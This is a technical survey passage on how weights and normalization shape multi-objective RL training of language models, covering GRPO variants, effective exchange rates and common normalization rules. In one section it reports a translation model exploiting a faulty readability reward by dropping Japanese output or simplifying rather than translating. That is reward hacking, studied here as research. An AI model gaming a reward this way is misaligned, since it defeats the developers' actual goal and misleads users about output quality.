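If developers collect separate comparisons for each objective, each reward has its own noise unit. Drago and colleagues study a harder case, in which an expert compares two options on all objectives together. The expert can prefer either one, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the probability of a preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and the probability of "incomparable" depends on how much they vary, scaled by a sensitivity parameter $\gamma$.

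If the true rewards are linear in known features and the comparisons are varied enough, the answers determine the sum of the objectives, but they determine how each objective departs from the average only up to an unknown factor $c$. This is because halving the departures and doubling $\gamma$ leaves the predicted answers unchanged. With two objectives, we also cannot tell from the answers which is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the objectives fit the answers equally well.

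These ambiguities change what a weight means. Drago and colleagues show that applying weights $w$ to the learned rewards is equivalent to applying different weights to the true ones:

$$\tilde{w} = \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1} + c\,U^{\top}\big(w - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of objectives, $\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}$ is the equal-weight vector, and $U$ is the unknown relabelling, rotation or reflection. Suppose there are two objectives and the developers set $\gamma$ to twice the expert's true value, so $c = 0.5$. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) on the learned rewards then act like (0.6, 0.4) on the true ones, or like (0.4, 0.6) if the labels are swapped.

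With three objectives, the result can be much worse. Even with $c$ = 1, an allowed rotation turns the weights (1, 0, 0) into (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). A user who asks only for the first learned objective would then get a policy trained to reduce the first true one. The converted weights always sum to one, but they can be negative. Only equal weights select the same policies whatever $c$ and $U$ are.

### How group-relative training uses rewards

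The training algorithm can change the scale again. A common choice for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. With several rewards, the usual version works as follows:

1. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The reward functions score each response, and the algorithm adds up the weighted scores to get a total $S$.
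3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, $A = (S - \text{mean}(S))/\text{std}(S)$, is the response's *advantage*.
4. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and developers often add a KL penalty.

Step 3 divides every objective by the same number, so it keeps the exchange rate that the weights set. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) proves this. The division also removes the overall scale, so multiplying all the rewards by 10 leaves every advantage unchanged. Step 3 does not divide the KL penalty, so the penalty's coefficient, in units of the total reward, is $\beta$ times the group's standard deviation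 and varies from prompt to prompt.

### Rewards with a larger spread dominate

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how much influence a reward's spread gives it in an unweighted sum of $K$ rewards. In a large group, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

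where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training mostly follows the second.

Their alternative, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The paper compares the two methods on three responses:

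| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Total | Advantage, normalizing the total | Advantage, normalizing each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.26 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | **0.46** |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | **1.19** | −0.16 |

The advantages in the table are recalculated from the rewards. The paper's values for the first method, −1.38, 0.43 and 0.95, do not match the rewards it reports, although the ranking is the same.

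The two methods disagree about the best response. Response 3 leads response 2 by 0.4 on $R_1$ and trails it by 0.08 on $R_2$, so it has the higher total. The standard deviations are about 0.327 for $R_1$ and 0.043 for $R_2$. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes one point of $R_2$ count as much as about 7.6 points of $R_1$, which gives response 2 the higher total.

Which ranking is better depends on whether the rewards share a meaningful scale. If they do, for example because both measure the probability that a user is satisfied, the total is the better guide, and separate normalization exaggerates a small difference. If $R_2$ has a small spread only because of how its reward model was trained, separate normalization may be closer to what the developers want. Separate normalization also makes the advantages independent of the units, because multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies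 both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation by 10.

#### A translation model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested both methods on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for the readability of the Japanese. With a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters, normalizing the total raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it simplified the English sentence instead of translating it and got a readability score of 0.99.

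Normalizing each reward separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. Another language model rated the resulting translations better than the untrained model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent when the total reward was normalized instead.

The readability reward was also faulty, since it gave high scores to text in the wrong language. A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, helps separate this fault from the effect of scale. Without a correction, 68.7 percent of outputs were not in Chinese after training with the normalized total, compared with 5.6 percent after separate normalization. A large penalty for outputs in other languages reduced these shares to 1.2 and 0.6 percent, and the judge's preference rates were then close, at 71.5 and 74.0 percent. The larger spread of the readability reward had given the model more to gain from exploiting the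 fault, but repairing the reward removed most of the problem.

Giving rewards equal influence is also a choice. In another test, a reward model that favours long responses conflicted with a reward for matching a reference length. Normalizing each reward separately barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who cared mainly about response quality might prefer the other methods, which improved quality while lowering the length score.

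### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward within the group. It then applies the weights, adds the results and normalizes the sum across the whole training batch. This last step divides every objective by the same number, so it does not affect the balance between them.

The paper's main argument uses an example with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one response earns a total of 0 and the other earns 1, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response earns both rewards, for a total of 2. Normalizing each reward separately gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so succeeding on both objectives produces a stronger update.

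Another example from Liu, Dong and colleagues fails when the two rewards are weighted equally. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each has a total of 1. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel, so GDPO gives every response an advantage of zero, although Liu, Dong and colleagues write that the advantages would be nonzero.

The broader claim holds in many other cases. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply separate normalization to continuous rewards for the correctness, completeness and writing quality of image captions. They prove that when the competing responses are fixed, GRPO always gives two responses with the same total reward the same advantage, whereas separate normalization can give them different advantages.

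Whether GRPO is at fault here is debatable. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* gives the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which can receive identical scores. If accuracy and brevity are each worth one point and weighted equally, these responses are equally good by the developer's chosen weights. A developer who disagrees can give accuracy more weight. The objection about the strength of the update is more convincing, because the division makes a total of 2 look no better than a total of 1.

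Removing the division can also fail. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with correctness scores from −3 to 3 and format scores of 0 or 1. GRPO produced the right format 76 percent of the time and GDPO 81 percent, but GRPO without the division never did. Both versions of GRPO use the same exchange rate between correctness and format within each prompt. The division may have helped because it enlarges the remaining difference in format on prompts where all the responses are equally correct.

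#### Lower weights that change little

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights changes a model's priorities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was either 0 or 1. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

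Before training, 85.6 percent of responses to AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, exceeded the length limit. With equal weights, this share fell to 2.1 percent under GRPO and 0.2 percent under GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share clearly increased only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

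The researchers attribute this to a difference in difficulty. The models learned to write short responses within about 100 steps, while getting the answers right took much longer. It may also be partly because a response can be both short and correct. If the model can produce such a response, that response has the highest weighted sum at any positive weights, so changing the weights doesn't change which response is best.

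Separate normalization can add to the problem by penalizing rare failures heavily. Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, half are correct and one is too long. A correct response has a normalized correctness score of about 1, and the long response has a normalized length score of about −3.9. If the long response is also correct, its advantage is about −2.9 at a length weight of 1 and −0.9 at 0.5, and becomes slightly positive only at 0.25. The GDPO results also changed at that weight, but this penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO showed a similar pattern without normalizing each reward separately.

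Changing the reward worked better than changing the weight. When the researchers gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With this change in place, lowering the length weight steadily increased the number of overlong responses.

### The exchange rate varies by prompt

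Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the weights that the training applies to the original scores. For a prompt $x$, the advantage is

$$A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\sigma_i(x)} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i(x)}\,\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)\big)$$

The effective weight on reward $i$ is therefore $w_i/\sigma_i(x)$. The table below compares two invented prompts, with stated weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The last column shows how many points of harmlessness offset one point of helpfulness.

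| Prompt | $\sigma$ of helpfulness | $\sigma$ of harmlessness | Effective weights, summing to one | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about cooking | 2 | 0.5 | (0.37, 0.63) | 0.58 |
| A question about poisons | 0.5 | 2 | (0.90, 0.10) | 9.3 |

The stated weights imply that one point of helpfulness is worth 2.33 points of harmlessness, but neither prompt has that exchange rate. A point of harmlessness counts for less on the question about poisons, where the responses differ more in harmfulness. The weight per standard deviation is the same on both prompts, at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.

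Rownak and colleagues prove that, if every reward has a different standard deviation, the effective weights match the stated ones only when all the weight is on one objective. Their bound on the distortion implies that, if the largest standard deviation is four times the smallest, as on both prompts in the table, each effective weight is between a quarter of the stated weight and four times it.

The effective weights also change during training. If a fraction $p$ of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it makes a stated weight of 0.5 act like 1.0 when half the responses succeed and like about 2.1 when 15 out of 16 do. Once every response in a group succeeds, the reward has no effect on that prompt's update. So no fixed weighted sum of the original rewards describes what training improves.

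Normalizing rewards per prompt can change even the Pareto set, because the multiplier $1/\sigma_i(x)$ usually differs between prompts. Computing the normalization constants once and keeping them fixed throughout training avoids this.

Two papers on training with constraints recommend opposite approaches. One of them, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), describes a method in which developers set a target, such as entering dangerous squares in a grid at most 1 percent of the time, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the policy meets it. The paper normalizes each reward separately and reports more stable control of the constraints in a grid world, simulated driving and mathematics.

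Rownak and colleagues instead add the weighted costs first and then normalize the sum. They train a controller for a hybrid truck that balances six costs, including fuel use and battery wear. Fixed reference constants already put these costs on a common scale, and users state a weight for each. If the exchange rate between the costs drifted, the stated weights would no longer serve their purpose. Drift does less harm in Girgis and colleagues' method, where nobody states the weights in advance and the algorithm keeps correcting them.

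### Giving more weight to rewards with a larger spread

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, treat a large spread as a sign that a reward has more to teach the model. Like GDPO, their method normalizes each reward separately, but it then multiplies each stated weight by that reward's standard deviation. The weight on normalized reward $k$ becomes

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

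This appears to be the opposite of what Ichihara and colleagues recommend, and algebraically it undoes the separate normalization. Each normalized reward already contains a division by $\sigma_k$, so the two cancel:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO with a weighted total, so it applies the stated weights to the original scores and, like GRPO, depends on their units. For the three responses in the earlier example, equal weights give advantages of about −0.97, 0.05 and 0.92, so response 3 is again the best.

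GRPO and DVAO differ only in the denominator. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the weighted total, which is smaller than DVAO's denominator unless the rewards are perfectly correlated, in which case the two are equal. DVAO therefore makes smaller updates, especially on prompts where the rewards conflict.

In math tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, DVAO averaged 42.2 percent accuracy, compared with 39.0 percent for normalizing the total and 38.8 percent for normalizing each reward. It also met the length limit more often than either. All three used equal weights. DVAO and normalizing the total also have the same exchange rate between rewards, so the difference in their results must come from the size of the updates, the relative influence of each prompt, or chance.

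Results vary between research groups. In the same tests, GDPO reached 13.4 percent accuracy, below the untrained model's 25.8 percent, although Liu, Dong and colleagues had found it better than GRPO on most mathematics benchmarks. On tool use with a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO was more accurate than both simpler methods. These comparisons do not show that one way of normalizing is best in general.

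### When a weighted update harms an objective

Lu and Jiang call it *cross-objective interference* when training improves some objectives but worsens others. Under their covariance condition, described earlier, a small update lowers any reward that has negative covariance with the weighted sum.

For two objectives, we can write the condition in terms of their standard deviations and correlation $\rho$. The covariance of $r_1$ with the weighted sum is

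$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,\; w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2) = \sigma_1\,\big(w_1\sigma_1 + \rho\,w_2\sigma_2\big)$$

This is negative when the rewards conflict ($\rho < 0$) and $w_1\sigma_1$ is smaller than $|\rho|\,w_2\sigma_2$. Shrinking the scale of the first reward can therefore make an update lower that reward instead of raising it. In the three-response example, the correlation is about −0.94 and $R_2$ has a much smaller spread than $R_1$, so training on the plain sum lowers $R_2$.

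Normalizing each reward separately sets both standard deviations to 1. The update then lowers the first reward only if $w_1 < |\rho|\,w_2$, which is impossible when the weights are equal. With three or more objectives, an update with equal weights can still lower a reward. This happens, for example, when one of three rewards has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two.

Putting rewards on the same range does not prevent interference. Lu and Jiang's experiments used rewards between 0 and 1, but 19 of 30 training runs on a set of mathematics problems showed interference, always at the expense of accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when also trained to be clear and concise, so the other objectives caused much of the loss.

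The covariance condition explains some of the declines. In a test of instruction following, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on about 42 percent of prompts, and helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value while success at following constraints rose by 0.19. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell well below its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1 percent of prompts.

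The condition also failed to predict a more extreme case in news summarization. As training made the summaries more faithful, they shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Yet the covariance for coverage was negative on only about 2 percent of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute this failure to the fact that the condition describes a single small update, whereas these declines built up over many.

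## What each common normalization makes a weight mean

Developers can keep the exchange rate the same across prompts by computing the normalization constants once, from a fixed set of responses or policies, but they still have to choose which constants to compute. Most rules subtract an offset from reward $i$, which doesn't affect the choice of policy, and divide by a positive scale $s_i$. At equal weights, a change of $s_1$ in the first reward then counts as much as a change of $s_2$ in the second.

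The table lists six common rules. A lower-case $r$ is the score of one response, and $R$ is a policy's average score.

| Rule | Normalized reward | Worth the same at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | One standard deviation of each reward in a dataset |
| Min–max | $(r-\min)/(\max-\min)$ | The full observed range of each reward |
| Ideal–nadir | $(R-R^{\text{nadir}})/(R^{\text{ideal}}-R^{\text{nadir}})$ | The distance from the worst to the best value of each objective on the Pareto front |
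| Gain over the reference | $(R-R(\pi_{\text{ref}}))/(R(\pi_i^*)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}}))$ | The whole improvement that a policy trained on that objective alone achieves |
| Batch rank | Share of the other responses in a batch that score lower | Overtaking the same share of the batch |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | The same percentage rise in the probability that a response is "good" |

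The last two rules are not linear, so they have no single scale $s_i$.

### One example under three rules

Suppose in a dataset, reward 1 has a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20, while reward 2 has a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 4. Three policies, D, E and F, have average rewards of (10, 0.5), (7, 2.5) and (4, 3.5). The table gives each policy's total at equal weights, converted to units of reward 1.

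| Rule | One unit of reward 2 is worth | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 1 unit of reward 1 | **10.5** | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Z-score | 2 units of reward 1 | 11 | **12** | 11 |
| Min–max | 5 units of reward 1 | 12.5 | 19.5 | **21.5** |

Each rule selects a different policy. The z-score and min–max choices differ because the range is 10 standard deviations for reward 1 but 4 for reward 2. They would be the same if the ratio of range to standard deviation were equal for both rewards. This ratio often differs between reward models because a few extreme scores can lengthen a range considerably while barely changing the standard deviation.

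### Z-scores over a dataset

Computing z-scores requires only a set of scored responses, but the result depends on which set is used. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2 in two datasets. One contains everyday questions, where almost every response is safe and harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other contains prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and harmlessness has a standard deviation of 2. At equal weights, a point of harmlessness is worth four points of helpfulness under the first dataset and one under the second. "Equal weights on z-scored rewards" could therefore describe different trade-offs in two papers.

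Differences between prompts can also distort z-scoring. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward can differ from prompt to prompt. These differences add to the standard deviation computed over the whole dataset. Suppose that both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt. If the second reward's average also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.73, its overall standard deviation is 2. Z-scoring then halves its influence for no good reason. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

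Developers also have to decide when to compute the constants. If they keep updating them, the effective weights drift during training, as they do with normalization inside each group. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer medical questions and freeze the mean and standard deviation at the start to prevent this. The exchange rate still changes, because their method then adjusts the weights themselves by a rule the developers chose, based on each objective's difficulty, safety risk and overlap with the others.

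*One Model for All* (2026) uses running statistics instead, in the formula

$$\frac{r - r_{\text{mean}}}{2\,r_{\text{std}}} + 1$$

It then measures the squared distance between the normalized rewards and the weight vector. For an objective with a weight of 0.5, this distance is smallest when the reward is one standard deviation below the running mean. Even a weight of 1 corresponds only to an average reward. In this part of the method, a weight sets a target level for its objective, not an exchange rate between objectives.

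### Rewards-in-Context turns weights into targets

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also use weights to set targets. They score every response in a training set, convert the scores to z-scores and write them into the prompt to one decimal place. The model learns to produce the response that goes with those scores. A user can then request particular scores by writing them into the prompt.

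Users state weights, so the method needs a map from weights to target scores. With $N$ objectives, the main version is

$$f_i(w_i) = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) + r_i^{\min} & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

A single unusual response could distort the maximum and minimum of the dataset. Yang and colleagues therefore replace them with the extremes of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, which are generally around 4 and −4. With those limits, two objectives get these targets:

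| Weights | Target for objective 1 | Target for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 4 | 0.8 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 4 | −2.4 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | −4 |

Equal weights set the requested score to the maximum on both objectives, so they don't define an exchange rate between them. A weight of zero sets the requested score to the lowest in the range, whereas in a weighted sum it removes the objective, so the model isn't rewarded for doing badly on it. With three objectives, weights of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.4, 0.25) produce identical requests, because the first two weights are above one third in both.

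If the objectives conflict, the model may be unable to reach the maximum on both. The weights then don't determine which objective to sacrifice, and the outcome depends on what the model learned in training. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, raise a similar objection to SteerLM, an earlier method in which users specify target scores, warning that unattainable targets may produce uncontrolled responses. Yang and colleagues partly address this with a second round of training, in which the model trains on requests for the maximum on every objective except one.

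They also tried a linear map, which turns a weight of 0.5 into the midpoint of the range, so equal weights make an average response the target. This version performed worse. Another map they tried turns equal weights into targets of about 1.7 on both objectives, while the main version turns them into targets of 4. The two versions still had very similar trade-off curves, so similar curves don't show that a given weight means the same thing in both.

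The targets are also specific to the reward models that supplied the training scores. When Lee and colleagues re-scored the outputs of several methods with reward models that none of the methods had used in training, the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, while their own method stayed ahead. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models instead of the goals those models were meant to measure.

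### Min–max over observed rewards

Min–max normalization depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one response can change it. Kim and colleagues' helpfulness scores ran from −25.38 to 11.06. If the lowest score came from a single garbled response and the next lowest was −10, removing that response would raise the effective weight of helpfulness by 73 percent.

The range can also depend on how many responses are scored. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 5 standard deviations in a sample of 100 and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000. A reward that is always 0 or 1 has a range of 1 in both samples, provided both values occur. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 would therefore cut the normally distributed reward's influence relative to the 0-or-1 reward by about a third.

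Gupta and colleagues' MO-ODPO rescales each reward with fixed bounds. The method generates two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted sum of these rewards as better, and trains on that label alone. Lee and colleagues explain that without a common scale, the reward that varies most would decide nearly every label. But when they reimplemented the method with rescaling on a 7-billion-parameter model, different weights still produced nearly the same rewards. They attribute this to the underlying model, which has to produce responses that differ on both objectives before a change of weights can alter the labels.

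*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the minimum and maximum only over recorded trajectories with similar weights, so the scale depends on the weights. Suppose both rewards have a range of 10 among trajectories near equal weights. Near (0.9, 0.1), every trajectory does well on reward 1, so its range is only 2, while the range of reward 2 is still 10. In a weighted sum of these normalized rewards, moving from equal weights to (0.9, 0.1) would raise the value of a unit of reward 1 from 1 to 45 units of reward 2, compared with 9 if the ranges were fixed.

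#### Weights on a unit sphere

Wang, Lin and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, rescales ratings of helpfulness and verbosity to 0 to 100 and represents a user's preference as a direction, using weights whose squares sum to one. A weight can be negative, so (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity.

A weight of 0.8 on the unit circle is not comparable with a weight of 0.8 in most other papers. It gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 between the two objectives, or about 1.33 to 1, whereas the ratio would be 4 to 1 if the weights summed to one. Rescaled to sum to one, (0.8, 0.6) becomes about (0.57, 0.43). Converting (0.8, −0.6) requires redefining the second objective first, for example by replacing a negative weight on verbosity with a positive weight on brevity.

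The strongest penalty on verbosity that Wang, Lin and colleagues use is the direction (0.71, −0.71), which they describe as "a balance favoring less verbosity". With these weights, avoiding one point of verbosity is worth losing one point of helpfulness. Human annotators rated verbosity on a scale from 0 to 4, so one step on their scale is worth 25 points of helpfulness. That balance comes from the rating scales, and the method includes no check on whether users would accept it.

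The length of the weight vector makes no difference in this method. For each prompt and direction, the model generates 16 responses, and training keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which response that is. The length would matter in training with a KL penalty, where weights of (0.71, 0.71) would make the weighted reward about 41 percent larger relative to the penalty than weights of (0.5, 0.5).

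### The range between ideal and nadir points

The ideal point contains the best value of each objective on the Pareto front, and the nadir point contains the worst. Dividing each objective by the difference between these two values scales it by how much it varies among efficient policies. Bad responses then don't affect the scale if no efficient policy would give them.

With two objectives, this normalization gives one end of the front a score of (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), so the two ends always tie at equal weights. Equal weights therefore don't suit a user who clearly prefers one end.

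The scale depends on which policies are available. For the earlier policies A (4, 1), B (3, 3) and C (1, 4), the ideal point is (4, 4) and the nadir point is (1, 1). At equal weights, B wins with 0.67, while A and C each score 0.5. If someone then trains a new policy, G, that scores (10, 0), the range of the first objective grows from 3 to 9 and that of the second from 3 to 4. C now scores 0.5 and B scores 0.49, so C ranks above B even though neither policy has changed.

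Finding the worst and best values also requires solving much of the problem in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preference weights as input, uses zero as the worst value and the highest reward seen so far as the best. If training doubles the best value on one objective, each unit of that objective counts half as much from then on. According to the paper, this may make training unstable, but the agent eventually learns the optimal behaviour.

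The nadir point is especially hard to find. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) uses several costs to learn which explanations people prefer. The best value of each cost is easy to compute by minimizing that cost alone, but the paper can only approximate the worst value, and its approximation is too high. Overestimating a cost's range by a factor of 3 cuts its effective weight to a third. The paper also considers using the larger cost in the most recent pair of explanations instead, but then the same explanation can have a different normalized cost when it is paired with a different explanation.

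### Gain over the reference policy

Another rule measures each objective as improvement over the reference policy, the policy that training starts from. Developers train one specialist per objective, and that specialist's improvement on its objective counts as one unit. At equal weights, half of the possible improvement in helpfulness is worth as much as half of the possible improvement in harmlessness.

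The extra compute is one training run per objective. Lee and colleagues needed about 18.5 GPU hours to train specialists for two objectives, roughly twice as many as their single model took. Methods that merge specialists already require these runs.

The rule works badly when the reference policy is already good at something. If a specialist raises helpfulness from 1 to 5 but can raise harmlessness only from 3.8 to 4, one point of harmlessness becomes worth 20 points of helpfulness. Small errors in measuring the harmlessness gain would then greatly change the weights.

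The result can also depend on the original units, which a normalization should remove. Suppose each specialist trains with the same, fairly large KL coefficient $\beta$. The earlier formula for how expected reward responds to its weight implies a gain of about $\sigma_i^2/\beta$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ across the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Multiplying a reward by 10 makes this gain 100 times larger, because the larger reward also moves the specialist further from the reference policy. Dividing the rescaled reward by its gain then gives it a tenth of its former influence.

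Training every specialist to the same KL divergence $\kappa$, instead of with the same $\beta$, solves this. For small departures from the reference, the divergence is about $\sigma_i^2/(2\beta^2)$. Setting this equal to $\kappa$ and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma_i\sqrt{2\kappa}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ is the same for every objective. The rule is then approximately a z-score that ignores differences between prompts.

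### Ranks within a batch

A rank needs no dataset, bounds or specialists. Lee and colleagues use a smoothed version, in which response $j$ in a batch of size $B$ gets the score

$$\tilde r_j = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j' \ne j} \sigma\big(\tau\,(r_j - r_{j'})\big)$$

When $\tau$ is very large, each term is 1 if response $j$ scored higher than the other response and 0 if it scored lower, so the total is an ordinary rank. Any increasing transformation of the reward then leaves the score unchanged. But the rank discards the size of each difference, so a response slightly more harmful than the rest of its batch gets the same rank as one that is catastrophically more harmful.

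Lee and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, so the result still depends somewhat on the size of the differences, and therefore on their units. A lead of 0.1 over another response contributes 0.525, and a lead of 10 contributes almost exactly 1. Measured from the neutral value of 0.5, the larger lead counts 20 times as much as the smaller one, compared with 100 times on the raw scale. If every difference in the batch is small, the formula is nearly linear with the same slope for every objective, so the weights trade one objective against another at nearly the same rate as on the raw scale.

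#### What the comparison with min–max shows

Lee and colleagues train the model on the raw weighted rewards and use the batch scores only to help choose the mix of weights it trains on. Their method keeps shifting this mix toward the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

Replacing the batch scores with min–max normalization produced similar fronts for both pairs of objectives tested, averaged over five runs. Varying $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5 also made little difference. This is good evidence that the choice of normalization at that step hardly affects the trade-offs the model can reach. The practical benefit of the batch scores is that developers don't need to know the range of each reward.

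The experiment provides little evidence about what an individual weight means. In both versions, a weight of 0.7 multiplies the same raw reward during training, so the intended exchange rate is the same. Two fronts can also be close even when a given weight corresponds to different points on them. Lee and colleagues saw a hint of this for harmlessness and helpfulness, where moderate values of $\tau$ spaced the points somewhat more evenly than the largest value. To test what a weight means, they would have to normalize the training rewards and compare the policies at each weight.

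### The log-sigmoid of a centred reward

In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a transformation with a different aim. They call a response "good" on an objective if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $p_i = \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$. If judgments on different objectives are independent, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of the $p_i$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

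$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

If one response has a 90 percent chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another has chances of 45 and 99 percent, their raw rewards have the same sum. But the chance of being good on both objectives is 81 percent for the first response and about 45 percent for the second, so the transformed sum is clearly higher for the first.

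The exchange rate now differs between responses because the slope of $\log\sigma$ is $1 - p_i$, the probability that the response is not good on that objective. If a response has a 90 percent chance of being good on helpfulness and a 50 percent chance on harmlessness, a small gain in harmlessness is worth five times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the emphasis on each objective through its reference value instead of a weight, because they see no clear interpretation for weights here. Lowering the reference value for helpfulness makes more responses good enough on helpfulness, so training concentrates on harmlessness. When the best weighted sum in their comparison gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, they raised the helpfulness reference from the median of the starting model's responses to the 75th percentile.

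To find good reference values for helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If the reference is far too high, the transformation's slope is close to 1 everywhere, so it has almost no effect. If the reference is too low, training stops improving responses too early. In a test on helpfulness, using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. Centring the rewards without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected for an offset.

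In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness together, the transformed sum outperformed the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both objectives, which is very close to what the transformation optimizes. The result therefore supports the transformation for developers who want responses to be acceptable in every respect, but not for those who would accept a large loss on one objective for a larger gain on another.

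The transformation also depends on the original scale. If longer training doubles every gap between scores, the probabilities $p_i$ change even though people's preferences stay the same.

### MPO corrects only the offset

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine policies that developers have already trained on single objectives. They first apply what they call a normalization operator to each reward:

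$$\mathcal{P}(r(x,y)) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)\Big]$$

They write that this projects the rewards onto a shared scale. However, the term after the minus sign is an average over the reference policy's responses, so it is the same for every response to a given prompt. It therefore cancels from any difference:

$$\mathcal{P}(r(x,y)) - \mathcal{P}(r(x,z)) = r(x,y) - r(x,z)$$

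The operator fixes the offset for each prompt but leaves the scale unchanged, so multiplying the reward by 10 still makes every difference 10 times larger.

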